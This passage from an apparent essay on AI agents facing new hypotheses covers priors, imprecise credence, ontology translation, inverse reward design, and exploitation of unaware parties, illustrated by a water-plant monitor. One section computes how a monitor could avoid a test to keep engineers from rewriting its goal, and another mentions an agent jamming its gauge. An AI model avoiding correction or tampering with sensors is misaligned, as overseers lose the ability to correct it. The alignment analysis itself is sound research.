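An agent that can't start with every hypothesis can act as if it had started with the ones it now knows. According to LessWrong's *Problem of Old Evidence*, Bayesians typically solve that problem by pretending that all the hypotheses were around "from the very beginning". When an agent with this kind of open-minded prior learns of a new possibility, it works out what its prior should have been at time zero, before any evidence, had it known of that possibility. It then conditionalizes on everything it has observed since.

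Unlike taking credence from a catch-all, this method also lets the AI revise its old priors. For example, the monitor that relied on repair records could lower its prior for a sensor fault without changing its prior for a leak.

The weakness is that the agent chooses the prior in hindsight. It has to imagine not knowing evidence that it does know, and it can easily pick a prior to get a particular answer. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that, unless something limits the choice of prior, every posterior corresponds to some prior. A monitor could reach a credence of 0.5 in tampering by claiming that the right prior had been 1/6, since (1/6 × 5) / (1/6 × 5 + 5/6) = 0.5. With the same evidence and likelihoods, equal priors of 1/3 for the three explanations would lead to 0.71, while the reserved share of 0.03 led to 0.13.

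Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest setting such priors from base rates or other objective information. For the monitor, that could mean police reports of break-ins at similar plants. A share reserved in advance is similarly useful, because the monitor estimated the 0.03 before it had considered tampering. If it later wants to give tampering a prior of 1/6, it has to explain why its reserve was far too small.

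### When no single number seems right

These methods can give credences that differ by a factor of five or more, and some philosophers conclude that an agent shouldn't settle on one number. They represent its opinion with a set of credence functions, an approach called imprecise credence. Suppose the monitor thinks that any prior for tampering from 0.01 to 0.30 is defensible. After it takes the recovery into account, its credence ranges from about 0.05 to about 0.68.

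A set of credences like this may not determine a choice. If a guard costs 2 and prevents a loss of 10 whenever there has been tampering, the expected value of hiring one ranges from −1.5 (10 × 0.05 − 2) to 4.8 (10 × 0.68 − 2). A common rule, maximality, rules out an option only if some other option is better under every credence in the set. Here it rules out neither hiring a guard nor doing without one.

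Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about altruism under unawareness, argues that when people try to do the most good for everyone, now and in the distant future, the total effects of their actions always depend on many possibilities nobody has thought of. Some of these would turn a good project into a harmful one. The possibilities people have discovered are no guide to the rest, because people tend to discover what interests them or what their friends discuss, and nobody knows which way this skews the sample. Any single estimate of a project's total effects would therefore be arbitrary, and the range of reasonable estimates is so wide that we can seldom rank one project above another.

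This argument also shows that the Good-Turing estimate depends on each observation being drawn in the same way as the last. That is plausible for a log of diagnosed alarms, but not for ideas about the distant future. DiGiovanni contrasts questions about the distant future with local ones, where people can usually be precise enough to act.

### Do imprecise agents stop learning?

Critics reply that agents without definite credences will fail to act, and so will never get the evidence that would make their credences more precise. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) tests this with simulations. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code, and dan.pandori, a member of an online forum on effective altruism, reproduced and posted the results.

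In the first simulation, an agent has 500 turns. On each turn it chooses one of ten projects or a safe option worth 0. The projects' true values are drawn from a bell curve centered on 0, so about half do harm. The agent gets a noisy report on whichever project it chooses. The table shows the average total over 300 runs.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Learns from a single prior and acts when a project looks better than the safe option | About 661 |
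| Imprecise, picks freely | Chooses at random among the options that maximality allows | About 670 |
| Imprecise, cautious | Acts only if even its lowest estimate for a project is above 0 | 0 |
| Random | Chooses any project at random | Near 0 |

The cautious agent never acted in any of the 300 runs. Its estimates started out too wide for any project to pass its test, and they could not narrow without data from acting. The agent that picked freely started with equally wide estimates, but they did no damage because its choices produced data. By turn 100, the number of options it could not rule out had fallen from eleven to fewer than two.

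The second simulation supports DiGiovanni. In it, an agent chooses once between two actions, has no evidence that favors either, and never learns the outcome. An agent that makes a precise best guess does no better than a coin flip.

The third case concerns exploration. A familiar activity is worth 1 per turn. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per turn with probability p, and otherwise does harm worth 50 on first contact, after which the agent goes back to the familiar one. Over T turns, staying home is worth T. Exploring is worth 2T if things go well and T − 51 if they don't, since the agent also loses one turn. Exploring is therefore better on average when

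p × 2T + (1 − p) × (T − 51) > T, that is, when p > 51 / (T + 51).

Exploring is the better policy if p is above 0.34 for 100 turns, or above 0.09 for 500. If an agent can say only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9, it can't tell which policy is better over 100 turns. Over 500 turns, exploring is better for every p in that range, so the agent should explore.

DiGiovanni replied with three objections. First, he had never recommended inaction. He had only denied that impartial altruism favors any project over any other option, and people can have other reasons for choosing. Second, discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that determine whether an action does more good than harm. Third, nobody knows T, and if it could be either 100 or 500, the agent in the third example can't rank the two policies after all. dan.pandori accepted that the original argument does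 not strongly favor inaction, and said the remaining disagreement was about how much people can learn about long-run effects.

The simulations are more relevant to the monitor than to the distant future, because the monitor finds out within hours whether the pressure has recovered. But they don't justify picking freely among permissible actions at a water plant, because no project in the first simulation could do irreparable damage, whereas closing the wrong valve could cut off a hospital. When the monitor's credence in tampering ranges from 0.05 to 0.68, maximality permits it to hire a guard or do nothing. It may also be able to send someone to look at the valve, which is inexpensive, reversible, and would produce evidence to narrow the range.

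## Do goals survive a change in the hypothesis space?

However likely the monitor thinks tampering is, it can't choose between hiring a guard and doing nothing until it knows how good or bad each outcome would be. Its designers wrote its goal in terms of its old model, and a new model can cause two kinds of problem for that goal.

Suppose the monitor's goal is to keep the pressure in every pipe normal. An improved model might describe the plant as thousands of short stretches of moving water, each with its own pressure. "The pressure in the pipe" would no longer be one of the model's quantities, so the monitor would have to work out what its goal referred to. Alternatively, the monitor might learn that an intruder can contaminate the water without changing the pressure. The goal would still have a clear meaning, but it wouldn't specify how much clean water matters, and even a good translation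 of "pressure" into the new model wouldn't add that.

### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to describe the world and its goal. A utility function assigns a number to each state in the ontology, so when a new ontology replaces the old one, the function no longer applies. This is called an ontological crisis, and *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes one method for resolving it.

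Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, because its sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent with such a goal may manipulate its readings. For example, a monitor with the goal "the gauge reads normal" could achieve it by jamming the gauge.

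His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent gets an observation that depends on that state. The method uses two translation tables. One, φ, gives for each new state a probability distribution over old states. The other, ψ, translates from old to new. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states o:

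new U(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × old U(o).

The tables should let each model simulate the other. To check this for the old model, the agent does the following:

1. It takes a state in the new model and translates it into the old one.
2. It uses the old model to predict the result of an action.
3. It translates that result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction.

It repeats the exercise in the other direction, and also compares the observations that the two models predict. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, D. Write T₀ and T₁ for the old and new tables of what an action does, and A₀ and A₁ for the old and new tables of observations. A computer then searches for the φ and ψ that minimize

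D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ), summed over all actions, + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells. The program searched for a translation ten times from random starting points. Several searches got stuck on inferior solutions, and the table shows the best translation it found. The last column adds a different goal, standing in the old third cell, one step from the right end.

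| New cell | Old cell it translates to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is one step from the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, as common sense suggests it should, but the example is easy because the agent can see the right end in both models. The goal in the last column becomes blurred, with half credit for standing two steps from the end. Each old cell, when translated into the new model and back, returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, which fits de Blanc's observation that the round trip nearly recovers a cell. But the middle cell of the new corridor returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

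De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also doesn't cover continuous models, steps of different lengths or replacement sensors. He suggests that programmers could write the goal for one ontology and have it translated into many others before turning the agent on, but this helps only with ontologies they have already listed.

### Diamonds without atoms

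De Blanc's agent can at least adopt the better model. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because the amount of it seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. A companion article, *ontology identification*, shows what could go wrong if the programmers knew about atoms but not what they are made of.

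Suppose every hypothesis the agent starts with describes a universe of indivisible atoms, and its utility function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors. The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes these results directly, but one can reproduce them if an enormous computer somewhere in a universe of indivisible atoms simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The agent accepts this explanation and tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer. It is not obvious what it would do in our universe. The monitor made the same kind of mistake when it took the camera footage of a stranger as evidence of a leak, though its mistake is easier to correct.

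A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and go on making diamond. Yudkowsky called this rebinding the utility function and knew of no formula for it. It is difficult partly because physics doesn't settle every case. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and whether it counts toward the goal depends on what the designers care about. The agent could ask them, if it can still identify "the designers" in its new model. A practical agent will probably face this problem long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent the same objects and changes its goal's terms to match.

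Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an article from a reference site on AI alignment, recommends that if something valuable turns out to consist of other things, an agent should by default value those things in the same way. Its example is someone who wants the world to be warm and then learns that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This person could conclude that there is no real warmth and stop caring, or could value the motion. Both positions are stable, because an agent that holds either one has no wish to switch to the other. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer one over the other, and the article appeals to the intuitions of someone who is still undecided. An AI may have no such intuitions, in which case its designers have to choose the default.

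The default has an important exception. People once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. If someone had adopted the goal of having more caloric, the closest thing in modern physics might be electricity, but pursuing electricity would ignore why they wanted caloric. The article suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that made caloric seem valuable. De Blanc's method can't do this, because it looks for the closest match and has no record of why anyone wanted the original goal. Designers who want the monitor to do this should store the reason for each part of its goal, for example that normal pressure matters because people need water.

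### When several translations fit

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for when a concept or goal that was clear in one model becomes ambiguous in a better one. He applies this to reward functions, which score outcomes much as utility functions do. A reward function in the new model is a possible translation of the old one if the two match in every old situation. The goal has splintered if the natural translations score new situations differently.

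Suppose that throughout the monitor's training, the gauge read normal exactly when the pressure was normal, and customers received clean water at exactly those times too. Its goal could then translate as "the gauge reads normal", "the pressure is normal" or "customers receive clean water". If an intruder jams the gauge, it can read normal when the pressure isn't, and if an intruder contaminates the water, the pressure can be normal while customers receive dirty water. The monitor can be cautious or call an engineer when the translations disagree, even if it has no idea which one is right.

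Whether a goal splinters depends on which translations count as natural. "The pressure is normal, except next Tuesday" also agrees with every past case, so without some restriction every goal would splinter immediately. Armstrong requires natural translations to be simple to define, but admits that his definition uses many loose terms.

He also shows that an agent can miss an ambiguity if it translates its goal in stages. Suppose the monitor's model contains only gauge readings when training ends, so its goal becomes "the gauge reads normal". Later it adds water quality to the model. If it starts from its latest goal, it finds no ambiguity, because that goal refers only to the gauge. It would find the ambiguity by going back to its training, where clean water explains its rewards as well as a normal gauge reading does. Each new translation should therefore start from the original situations,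 so the monitor has to keep a record of them.

### Concepts that are guaranteed to carry over

Some concepts can survive almost any change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, by means of different hidden variables, or latents. At the plant, the observations could be the records of two gauges on the same main, with the old model as Alice and the new one as Bob. The theorem uses three conditions:

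- **Agreement:** both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation:** in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that model's latent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Alice's latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Given agreement and mediation, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural.

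A natural latent carries over because it can be written both as f(X₁) and as g(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But these two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Knowing Bob's latent therefore tells us Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if X₁ determines it. Bob could equally have used X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

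In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem allows for this by measuring errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails is the majority in each. Knowing the flips in one batch leaves an average of roughly 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 2 × 0.058, or 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

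Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas, which we can measure in any small part of it. Water pressure is similar because either gauge gives a good estimate of it, and the gauges' remaining errors are unrelated once we know the pressure. A new model that explains why the gauges agree must therefore determine the pressure, even if it describes only stretches of moving water. But it might not determine whether the pipe has an accidental leak, because neither gauge can distinguish a leak from an open valve.

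This gives designers a reason to define goals using quantities they can measure in several independent ways. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem proves that a translation exists without showing how to find it. Tampering can also break the theorem's conditions. If an intruder fakes one gauge's readings, the two gauges no longer determine the same pressure, so the guarantee fails in a case where it is particularly important.

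### Outcomes the goal never covered

Even a perfect translation of "pressure" leaves the monitor without a value for contaminated water. De Blanc's method would assign a bad one. It gives each new state a weighted average of the old states' utilities, so no new state can be rated worse than the worst old one. If contamination affects none of the monitor's readings, the method is likely to match "normal pressure, contaminated water" with "normal pressure" and give it the maximum utility.

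Karni and Vierø's theory of reverse Bayesianism leaves the value of a new outcome open, but it assumes that the agent's tastes over old outcomes stay the same. This assumption is stated as an axiom, invariant risk preferences. The axiom is redundant, because awareness consistency, the axiom that fixes the ratios of credences, already implies fixed tastes. Suppose p and q are lotteries over old outcomes, and the monitor used to prefer p. Compare an act that yields p in every old state with one that yields q in every old state, where both yield the same thing in each new state. Awareness consistency requires the monitor to keep preferring the first act, because the two acts don't differ in the new states. They differ only in p and q, so the monitor must still prefer p.

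The assumption can appear to fail. Suppose the monitor prefers restoring pressure in an hour by flushing the pipe to restoring it in three hours by a repair. It then learns that flushing stirs up lead, and its preference reverses. A defender can say that "pressure restored by flushing" was too coarse a description, and that the monitor's tastes over the finer outcomes, with and without lead, never changed. That reply works here, but it could explain away any change of taste, just as defenders of the ratio rule could protect it by saying that every discovery replaces the old propositions.

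We can instead give values to propositions of any size. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against the view that an agent's preferences must be defined over complete physical descriptions of the universe. In an alternative that goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For the monitor,

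V(normal pressure) = P(clean | normal pressure) × V(clean) + P(contaminated | normal pressure) × V(contaminated),

where V(clean) and V(contaminated) are the values of normal pressure with clean and with contaminated water. Suppose normal pressure had a value of 10, the probability of contamination is 0.01, and engineers decide that contaminated water is worth −500. If the 10 came from surveys of customers over many years, it already includes any contaminated water they received, so clean water must be worth (10 + 5) / 0.99, or about 15.2. If the designers chose 10 with clean water in mind, clean water keeps that value and normal pressure falls to 0.99 × 10 − 5 = 4.9. As with the credences from the repair records, the right revision depends on where the old number came from. The −500 has to come from people in either case.

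Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given and leave analyzing them to others. This assumption fits their example of the conservationist, who wants to get rid of weeds and pests both before and after she realizes that the moth might become a pest. It doesn't fit what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change what a person cares about in ways that nobody can fully assess beforehand. A person may have no choice about whether an experience changes their values, but the designers of an AI have to decide whether a discovery may change its goal or only how it pursues that goal.

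### Treating the stated goal as evidence

Engineers have tried to build robots that can cope with incomplete goals. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, but forgets that the robot might encounter lava.

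They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in the places they have in mind. If w is the true reward function and r is the one the designer wrote, then

P(r | w) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward from the behavior that r produces in training),

where a higher β means a more skillful designer. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer w from r. Since the training map contains no lava, every possible reward or penalty for lava would lead to the same behavior there. The designer's silence about lava is therefore no evidence that lava is harmless, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

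Uncertainty alone wouldn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one cell of lava saves 1 point, and the robot thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. On average the lava is worth 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considers likely. The shortcut is then worth 1 − 10 = −9, and the robot goes around.

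Experiments on simulated maps tested this. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a lava detector that the designer had never used. In the harder ones, it had only 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer fitted a reward to examples of the familiar terrains, with +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, and it did about as well with the 50 raw numbers as with the detector. Both robots did much worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that first labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labeled some lava as target. This is another reason for an agent to keep raw data, as the food inspector should have done with her positive tests.

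A robot that plans for the worst also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that theirs would steer around a giant pot of gold, and they expected it would do better to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the robot recorded terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue, perhaps no simple weighting of those colors would describe what the designer wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also needs a prior over the possible true rewards. So the robot can handle terrain its designer never considered, but only if its existing measurements can represent what is wrong with that terrain.

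### Learning the missing part from people

People sometimes correct a robot for reasons it can't represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who pushes a robot arm toward the table because they want it to carry cups low. The robot's possible goals don't include distance from the table. A standard Bayesian robot would adopt whichever goal on its list best fits the push.

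Bobu and colleagues' robot also estimates how well any of its goals explains the push. It assumes that people choose a movement with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on the goal. If two movements differ in cost by 1 and people pick the lower-cost one 95 percent of the time, β is about 2.9. If they pick it half the time, β is 0 and the goal explains nothing. Roboticists had usually fixed β in advance as a measure of human carelessness, but this robot infers it together with the goal. When β is low for every goal on its list, the robot treats this as a sign that the list may be incomplete and learns less from the push. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with many possible goals will often find one that fits a single push fairly well and will mistake the rest for noise. It may then need many different corrections before it detects that the list is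 incomplete.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a way to learn the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for "feature traces". If the person wants it to keep a mug away from a laptop, they place the robot's arm above the laptop and move it steadily away. The robot assumes that the missing feature was strong at the start and weakened along the way, so every pair of positions on a trace provides a comparison. The average trace in the experiments had 39 positions, which gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot adds it to its reward function with a weight of 0. Then, like the inspector with her test strips, the robot returns to old evidence, the push that it couldn't explain, and uses it to adjust the weight.

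Bobu and colleagues tested their method on a seven-jointed robot arm that knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and had to learn a third that mattered. They compared it with a method that learned the reward from complete demonstrations of the task. The demonstrations were longer than the traces, averaging 61 positions, but the reward learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data. They then asked 12 people to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The resulting features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.096), though 12 people are too few to show that they were equally good. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the experimenters told them which features to teach. Someone who corrects a robot at home has to work out which feature it is missing, and Bobu and colleagues doubt that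 people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a longer paper, extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. People first teach the robot each feature separately, then teach it how to combine them.

More recent work lets robots and people discuss the gap in words. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on the observation that people's demonstrations vary little in the respects they are careful about. If someone always keeps a cup upright but carries it at many heights, the robot can't tell whether height matters. It says so and asks for demonstrations that address height. In simulations and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the person's reward significantly better with such questions than with random ones. But it can measure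 this variation only in features it already has. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which focuses questions about people's preferences on uncertain features, also starts from a given set of candidate features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes closer to awareness growth, because it uses what people say to revise the list of features itself. Demonstrations then determine how much each feature matters. This split suits the monitor, because an engineer can mention contamination in one sentence, but it takes further questions to learn how many hours without water are better than one hour of contaminated water.

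### Could an agent prefer not to know?

An agent that expects a discovery to change its goal may have a reason to avoid the discovery. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the utility an agent expects, but his proof assumes that the agent will use the evidence to pursue the goal it has now.

Suppose the monitor's goal is simply the number of hours of normal pressure over the next 100 hours. It has learned that the water may be contaminated, and gives this a credence of 0.1. A free test would settle the matter. If the test finds contamination, engineers will rewrite the monitor's goal, and it will then shut off the supply. By its present goal:

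Without the test: 100 hours.

With the test: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 hours.

The monitor does better by not testing, and it can work this out just by predicting what will happen to its goal, even if it has no aversion to the truth. An agent has no such motive to avoid testing if it has never considered that its goal might change, or if it plans only a few minutes ahead.

The diamond maximizer that believes only in indivisible atoms has a different defect. Its utility function counts no diamonds in a universe made of anything else, so nothing it does there matters to it. *Ontology identification* points out that such an agent behaves exactly as if it gave those universes a credence of 0. Suppose a version of this agent could consider quantum universes and gave them a credence of 0.999, leaving 0.001 for universes of indivisible atoms. If one plan would make 100 diamonds in a universe of indivisible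 atoms and another would make 50, it would choose the first, whatever the two plans would do in a quantum universe. This agent has no reason to avoid learning about quantum physics, but what it learns doesn't lead it to make diamonds in the real world.

Inverse reward design suggests a way to remove the motive. Suppose the monitor's goal is to do what the engineers want, its instructions about pressure are evidence of what that is, and it expects them to count each hour of contaminated water as −5. Then:

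Without the test: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−500) = 40.

With the test: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

The monitor now has a strong reason to test the water, because the result helps it pursue a goal that the discovery doesn't change. This solution has the same weakness as the robot in the lava. If the monitor's prior assigns zero probability to engineers caring about contamination, it will count every hour of normal pressure as a success and still prefer to skip the test.

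## Can someone exploit an agent by telling it of new possibilities?

The engineer who mentioned tampering wanted to help, but an intruder at the north valve could make a similar remark to mislead the monitor, telling it that somebody may have tampered with the *south* valve. If the monitor had never considered this and has only one guard, it may send the guard to the wrong end of the plant. The intruder doesn't have to lie, because the message only raises a possibility.

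Whoever knows more has two advantages. First, the intruder chooses which possibilities to mention, and the monitor can't see what the intruder left out. Second, the monitor can't become unaware of the south valve again, and it has to consider the idea even to reject it. Its designers could restore a copy saved before the message arrived, but an agent that has overlooked something is easy to exploit too, like the monitor that would have bought a pair of bets on which it could lose 10 and never win anything.

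### What a better-informed party reveals

*Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) models an announcer who knows everything that might happen and can mention some of it to a decision maker before she acts. She must then judge how likely the possibilities she has just heard about are. The model always has an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behavior) where the announcer reveals nothing.

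But an announcer can sometimes gain more by speaking. *Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) describes a woman who owns something worth 1,000. It will suffer damage of 100 with probability 0.99 or 900 with probability 0.01. The insurer knows this, but she has thought only of the smaller loss, so she expects to lose exactly 100. She would pay up to 100 to insure against it. At that price, the insurer would pay out 99 on average and earn 1.

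Suppose the insurer instead offers to cover both losses. The offer makes her aware of the larger loss but doesn't tell her how likely it is, and she might give it a credence of 0.99. Her utility from a wealth of x is √x, so without insurance she expects

0.01 × √900 + 0.99 × √100 = 10.2.

She would be just as happy with a guaranteed wealth of 10.2², or 104.04, so she would pay up to 895.96 for full cover. The insurer's average cost is 99 + 9 = 108, which leaves an average profit of 787.96 at that price.

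The ratio rule, which Filiz-Ozbay requires the buyer to follow, doesn't protect her, because it places no limit on her credence in the larger loss. She could partly protect herself by asking why the insurer told her about it. If the larger loss had a probability of 0.99, the insurer would make only 3.96 by covering both losses. It could have made 99 by keeping quiet and selling her cover for only the smaller loss, which would hardly ever happen. The insurer's offer would therefore be foolish if her new credence were right, which is a reason to doubt that credence.

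The table extends the example to other credences.

| Her credence in the larger loss | Most she would pay | Insurer's profit, by her credence | Profit from keeping quiet, by her credence | Insurer's actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 111.96 | 3.96 | 1 | 3.96 |
| 0.75 | 775 | 75 | 75 | 667 |
| 0.99 | 895.96 | 3.96 | 99 | 787.96 |

If the agent asks why the insurer told her of the new possibility, she can rule out only credences above 0.75. At 0.75 the offer makes sense to her, and she still pays about seven times what the cover costs the insurer.

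Competition helps more. If several insurers know about both losses, there is an equilibrium in which all of them mention both and charge 108, the true average cost. Filiz-Ozbay also proves that when buyers have overlooked a large enough loss, there is no equilibrium in which competing insurers all make the same offer and mention nothing the buyers have overlooked, because any one of them could win the customers by mentioning that loss.

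A listener is much less likely to detect what a speaker leaves out. *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard* (Auster, 2012) considers a firm's owner who hires a manager and knows that a product might harm customers and be recalled. If the manager hasn't thought of a recall, the owner can offer a contract that pays nothing when one happens, and the manager won't ask for compensation for that risk. If the probability of a recall is 0.2, the owner expects to pay a fifth less than the manager expects to receive. But the manager's hard work makes a recall less likely, so the owner may want to mention it and tie the manager's pay to avoiding one. Auster finds that the owner does best to reveal events that are improbable but highly informative about the manager's effort. Under fairly mild conditions, the manager has no reason to be suspicious, because the contract is exactly what an owner with nothing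 to hide would offer.

The people who most need to hear about new possibilities may be the least likely to be told of them. Lei and Zhao (2021), in *Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study a financial expert who advises an investor. The expert reveals every possibility to an investor who already knows of many, but reveals only some or none to an investor who knows of few. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* similarly finds that when a buyer has overlooked only the possibility that some suppliers have low costs, no supplier tells her about it.

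Two people can also exploit each other's blind spots without saying anything. In Schipper's example, a share in a firm is worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce this by $20, and a potential buyer knows that an innovation might add $20. Neither has thought of the other's possibility. If each assigns a credence of 0.5 to the event they know about, the owner values the share at $90 and the buyer at $110, so both are glad to trade at $100. But the trade creates no value, so one person's gain is the other's loss.

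In standard models, people who start from the same prior can't profit from such a trade, because each would wonder what the other knew. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, prove that a common prior doesn't rule out the trade when people are unaware of different things. It still rules out common certainty that both strictly prefer to trade, meaning that both are certain of it, certain that the other is certain, and so on. In the example, the owner knows that the buyer has overlooked the lawsuit but is unaware of the innovation himself, so he expects her to value the share at exactly $100 and be indifferent to buying it. An early version of the paper, *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (2007), concludes that even a tiny transaction fee rules out speculative trade. If the buyer offered to pay such a fee, the owner would have good reason to ask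 what he had missed.

### Keeping to a plan made in ignorance

These victims lose money because they have the wrong credences or know too little. But an agent with reasonable credences can also lose money by becoming aware of a new possibility, if others can predict how it will react.

*Open-minded updatelessness*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, examines this problem for updateless agents. An updateless agent keeps to the plan it would have chosen at the start, even after it observes something that makes another action look better. The essay's example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or dare to keep going straight. Alice's opponent moves first, and he can perfectly predict how she would respond to either move. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and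 they crash.

Once her opponent has dared, Alice would do better to swerve. But if he predicts that she will swerve, he will dare. If she would dare no matter what he did, he would predict a crash and swerve, and she would get 0. An updateless Alice therefore plans to always dare.

This plan is riskier if some opponents are crazy, meaning that they dare whatever they predict. Let p be Alice's prior credence that her opponent is crazy. The expected utilities are:

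Always dare: p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p.

Swerve if he dares: −1, since both kinds of opponent dare against this plan.

Alice should therefore plan to swerve if p is greater than 1/10.

Suppose Alice has never considered that an opponent might be crazy, so she plans always to dare. To her surprise, her opponent dares, and it occurs to her that he may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility and keeps to her plan. Macé and colleagues reject this as a general policy because the original plan may have left out something important. It may also be impossible to follow, for example if Alice discovers a rule that forbids the action she planned.

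An open-minded Alice sets a new prior in hindsight and follows the plan it recommends from among those that fit what she has already done. She doesn't conditionalize on her opponent having dared. If she decides that the right prior was 0.3, always daring has an expected utility of −3 and swerving has −1, so she swerves.

A normal opponent can exploit this. He predicts that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1. If he had known she would never change her plan, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. He hasn't deceived her about how common crazy opponents are, and 0.3 may be a reasonable prior.

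| What Alice does once she has thought of crazy opponents | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected utility if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dares anyway | 0 | −10 | −3 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Macé and colleagues use this game to show that no policy can always be both optimal under the agent's new beliefs and safe from exploitation. Whenever p is above 1/10, the agent must swerve to act optimally but dare to avoid exploitation.

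They define two kinds of open-minded agent, each of which gives up one of these properties. One always follows the plan its new prior recommends. In this game it swerves, and so loses 1 against every normal opponent. The other revises its plans only if doing so wouldn't make it exploitable, and otherwise keeps to a plan it found acceptable before. It dares, so normal opponents leave it alone, but it crashes into crazy ones. Under its new prior, it loses an average of 2 more than it would by swerving.

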